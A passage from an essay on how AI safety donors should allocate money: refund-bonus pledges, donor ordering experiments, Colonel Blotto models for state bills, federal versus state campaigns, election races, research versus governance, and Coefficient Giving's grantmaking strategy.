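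Another is the conditional pledge, which binds only if total pledges reach a target, like the refund pact offered to the homeowners in Oliver and colleagues' example. Such a drive can still fail, because donors have no reason to pledge if they expect the others to hold back. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok designed a contract that pays pledgers a bonus if the drive fails, as Freiman also proposes. He describes it in Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) as Kickstarter with refund bonuses. The bonus gives donors a reason to pledge even if they expect the drive to fail. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested a version that pays the bonus only to early pledgers, and found it very effective at bringing in early money and raising the success rate.

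For the 60-vote bill, a target of $13.6 million gives pledgers the most for each dollar. Donors who disagree about bills could pledge the same money to several, and the first bill to reach its target would get the money. But pledges have drawbacks in politics. Someone has to be ready to pay the bonuses, the campaign cannot hire until the drive ends, and opponents can see from a public target how much money is coming.

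The order in which people give also matters. In *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) offered groups of four donors 12 projects to fund, giving one member 76 tokens and the others 48 each. In some groups the three smaller donors shared a favourite project, and in others their preferences made three projects equally good choices. The table shows how often the groups funded any project.

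| When the large donor gives | Smaller donors scattered | Smaller donors share a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the others | 48% | 59% |
| First | 76% | 71% |
| Last | 63% | 79% |

A large donor who goes first shows a scattered group where to put its money, and the gain from 48% to 76% is solid. Where the group already agrees, the large donor does more by waiting and filling the gap, but the difference between 71% and 79% could easily be chance, since there were only 15 groups in each cell. Going first also gives the large donor power over scattered groups, which mostly ended up funding its favourite, while groups that agreed among themselves mostly funded their own. Safety groups that want a say in which bill a large funder backs should therefore settle on one before the funder announces.

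Donors can also hand the choice to a pooled fund. In another experiment, reported in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019) found that an intermediary helped only when it was formally committed to funding projects that benefited the group. Without that commitment, people gave less and fewer projects succeeded than with no intermediary. A fund that names a bill and the amount it will take to pass it commits to more than one that says it will "support AI governance".

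### The case for spreading

The argument for concentrating assumes that the donor knows how far each bill is from its threshold. Suppose one bill expects 57 votes and the other 50, and a donor with $10 million cannot tell which is which. Putting everything on one at random gives 0.82 expected laws, and splitting gives 0.80. If spending $1 million across both bills first would reveal which is closer, the donor could put the other $9 million behind that bill and expect 0.98 laws.

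The same reasoning favours small grants in several states or countries before a large one anywhere. An advocate often has to ask a committee chair to learn whether they are open to a bill, and a draft that fails in one legislature may succeed in another.

Campaigns can also reuse each other's work. If drafting and research for the first bill save the second $3 million, a second campaign becomes worth starting at a budget of $17 million instead of $20 million. Such reuse already happens, as Illinois took most of the text of its AI legislation from California and New York.

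Opponents can also anticipate a concentrated campaign. Colonel Blotto games, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, model this problem. Two commanders each divide an army among several battlefields without seeing the other's plan, and the larger force wins each field. *Resource Allocation in Strategic Adversarial Interactions* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2026) reviews later uses in areas such as cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

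Say that safety groups have $6 million for bills in three states, their opponents have $7 million, and the bigger spender wins each state:

- If the safety groups put $2 million in each state, the opponents spend $2.1 million in each and win all three.
- If the safety groups openly put $6 million into one state, the opponents spend $6.1 million there and again win all three.
- If the safety groups secretly pick one state at random, the opponents can outspend them only by guessing right, so the safety groups win a state two times in three.

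Secrecy makes the difference in this example, not the number of states. Laboratory players worked this out in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), where the weaker side left some battlefields empty at random and the stronger side put something on every one. When the sides are equal, extreme concentration is a mistake. According to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024), plans that cover too few battlefields can never be part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing, while any plan that puts no more than twice the fair share on any battlefield can be part of one.

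The winner-take-all rule suits politics poorly because the bigger spender often loses. Valles and Beaglehole (2024) blame that rule and slow algorithms for the game's lack of practical use, and apply a more general version of the game to campaign budgets in *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting*. If money only shifts the odds, as in Tullock's contest, the advice changes. Safety groups that spread their $6 million against an even spread of $7 million win each state 6/13 of the time, or about 1.4 states on average. If they openly concentrate on one state and the opponents follow, they win about half a state on average. In a version of the 2009 experiment where spending only changed the odds, both sides divided their resources among the battlefields.

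Tullock's formula predicts generous returns for tiny campaigns, though, so whether a donor should spread or concentrate resources depends mostly on whether that formula or the S-curve fits better. The S-curve seems to fit a floor vote with a published whip count better, while Tullock's formula may better fit a dozen little-noticed state bills. Spending is also hard to keep hidden in Washington, where lobbyists report it every quarter.

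### One federal bill or several states

The earlier comparison put the federal campaign slightly ahead of the state one, at $32 of good per dollar against $30, but it assumed the president would sign the bill. If there is a 10% chance that Trump would sign, the federal return falls to about $3 per dollar, a tenth of the state figure, even before accounting for the bill's chances in the House. On these numbers, a donor should fund state campaigns until the White House changes hands or the federal measure can be attached to a must-pass bill. It still makes sense to spend a modest sum keeping a federal draft and its sponsors ready, for the same reason it makes sense to save for a policy window.

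A single federal law could override AI laws in every state at once, so spreading money across states still leaves the donor exposed to one large risk. A 30% chance of such a law would cut the expected return on state spending from $30 to $21 per dollar, and adding a sixth or a tenth state would not reduce that chance. The donor would do better to spend part of the money opposing the law in Congress, which is a single campaign with its own threshold.

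### One race or many

The two main AI networks put about two fifths of their primary spending into the race that Bores lost. The price of a vote in that race had risen sharply by April, which is a reason not to spend so much on it. At the launch-day price of $85,000 per percentage point, giving $200,000 to each of ten candidates in similar races would add about 24 points across the ten, or a quarter of a seat. Spending the same $2 million on one candidate in April, at up to $350,000 a point, would add about 6 points.

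This only holds if there are ten candidates worth electing. Neyman thought Bores might be the only member of the House to put AI safety first, and ten lukewarm supporters may not be worth one such member. If each is worth a tenth as much as Bores, spreading the budget achieves less than half as much as concentrating it.

Donors' conditions also limit the choice. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The nonprofit can therefore concentrate that money on a bill but not on a close race.

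### Advocacy or research

Technical research contains many separate problems, so its returns are probably close to the logarithmic curve, and a small gift does roughly its share of the good. A campaign for one law is closer to the S-curve. In the earlier example, with $200 million going to research and $50 million to a law that needed about $100 million (standard deviation $15 million), research was the better choice for a gift of $1 million and governance for one of $50 million. The table shows where the balance tips:

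| Size of gift | Units of good in research | Units of good in governance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| $10 million | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| $18 million | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| $68 million | 29 | 468 |

Research and the campaign for the law have equal returns at about $18 million, and the campaign's average return is highest at $68 million. Donors with less than $18 million should choose research unless they expect others to give the law a realistic chance of passing, and donors with much more should choose the law. Two donors who agree on all the facts can therefore rightly give to different fields because one has more money.

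The table also shows why splitting money between research and governance can be the worst choice. Someone who splits $68 million evenly adds about 16 units in research and 76 in governance, less than a fifth of what the full sum would add in governance. But the penalty for splitting would be smaller if the standard deviation were much larger or the law could pass in stages.

### What the largest funder says and does

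Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the AI safety giving that Manifund expects in 2026, so its strategy largely decides how concentrated the field is. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes "a diversified approach to AI giving" and says that the funder has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Its technical safety team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. The 2025 grants averaged less than $800,000 each, which is a reasonable way to fund research on many separate problems.

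Berger also says the funder has usually worked as a "marginalist", trying to make the last dollar do equal good in every area. He now wants it to give more attention to ambitious goals, because many of its best grants were far better than its marginal ones and became possible only after staff had found a founder or helped to build the organisation. This is close to the case for judging whole attempts. He also worries that funders who take responsibility for solving a problem start to treat grantees as subcontractors, whereas a marginal funder stays open to ideas from people who know the local conditions better.

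Limited staff time is another reason to concentrate resources. When each grant takes weeks of a grantmaker's time, a few large grants use that time better than many small ones. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post from a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, estimated that one new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The team had closed an open call for proposals to spend more time finding gaps and recruiting people to fill them.

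A commenter on the post named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply gave general reasons why a group that performs well can still be short of money, but did not discuss those five. The group may want a wider range of funders, be waiting for review, or have good uses for the money that fall below the large funder's bar. In the first two cases, a smaller donor can help without finding an idea that the large funder missed.

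Coefficient Giving has split its policy work between two teams. In July 2026 it hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to run a new team for US AI policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). The older governance team now concentrates on international policy. Watney talks about having well-vetted ideas ready and building institutions that do not yet exist, which is a bet on being prepared for many bills. Coefficient Giving still limits how widely it spreads its resources, since its call for governance proposals excludes work without major relevance to catastrophic risk.

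Cari Tuna, co-founder and chair of Coefficient Giving, gave a similar account in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She listed three kinds of AI work: showing what frontier systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people. She gave think tanks as an example of the policy work. She also said that one historic success would make a portfolio extraordinary even if its other bets failed, and that donors could achieve much more by coordinating. Coefficient Giving now runs pooled funds for other donors, and in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer.

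A funder of this size can spread its money across many campaigns and still concentrate it within each one. A budget of $1 billion would pay for about 70 attempts at $13.6 million each. The risk is that it pays for 200 partial attempts instead. The public accounts do not show whether the policy grants are funding full or partial attempts, because think tanks and training programmes contribute to many bills at once, and no vote count shows how close any of them came to succeeding.

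Tax law restricts what foundations can pay for, which is partly why money for particular bills and candidates comes mostly from other sources, such as Public First Action and its donors. A donor who can fund lobbying may therefore find that a large funder has already paid for the draft, the research and the trained staff, and that the campaign needs only a few million dollars more.
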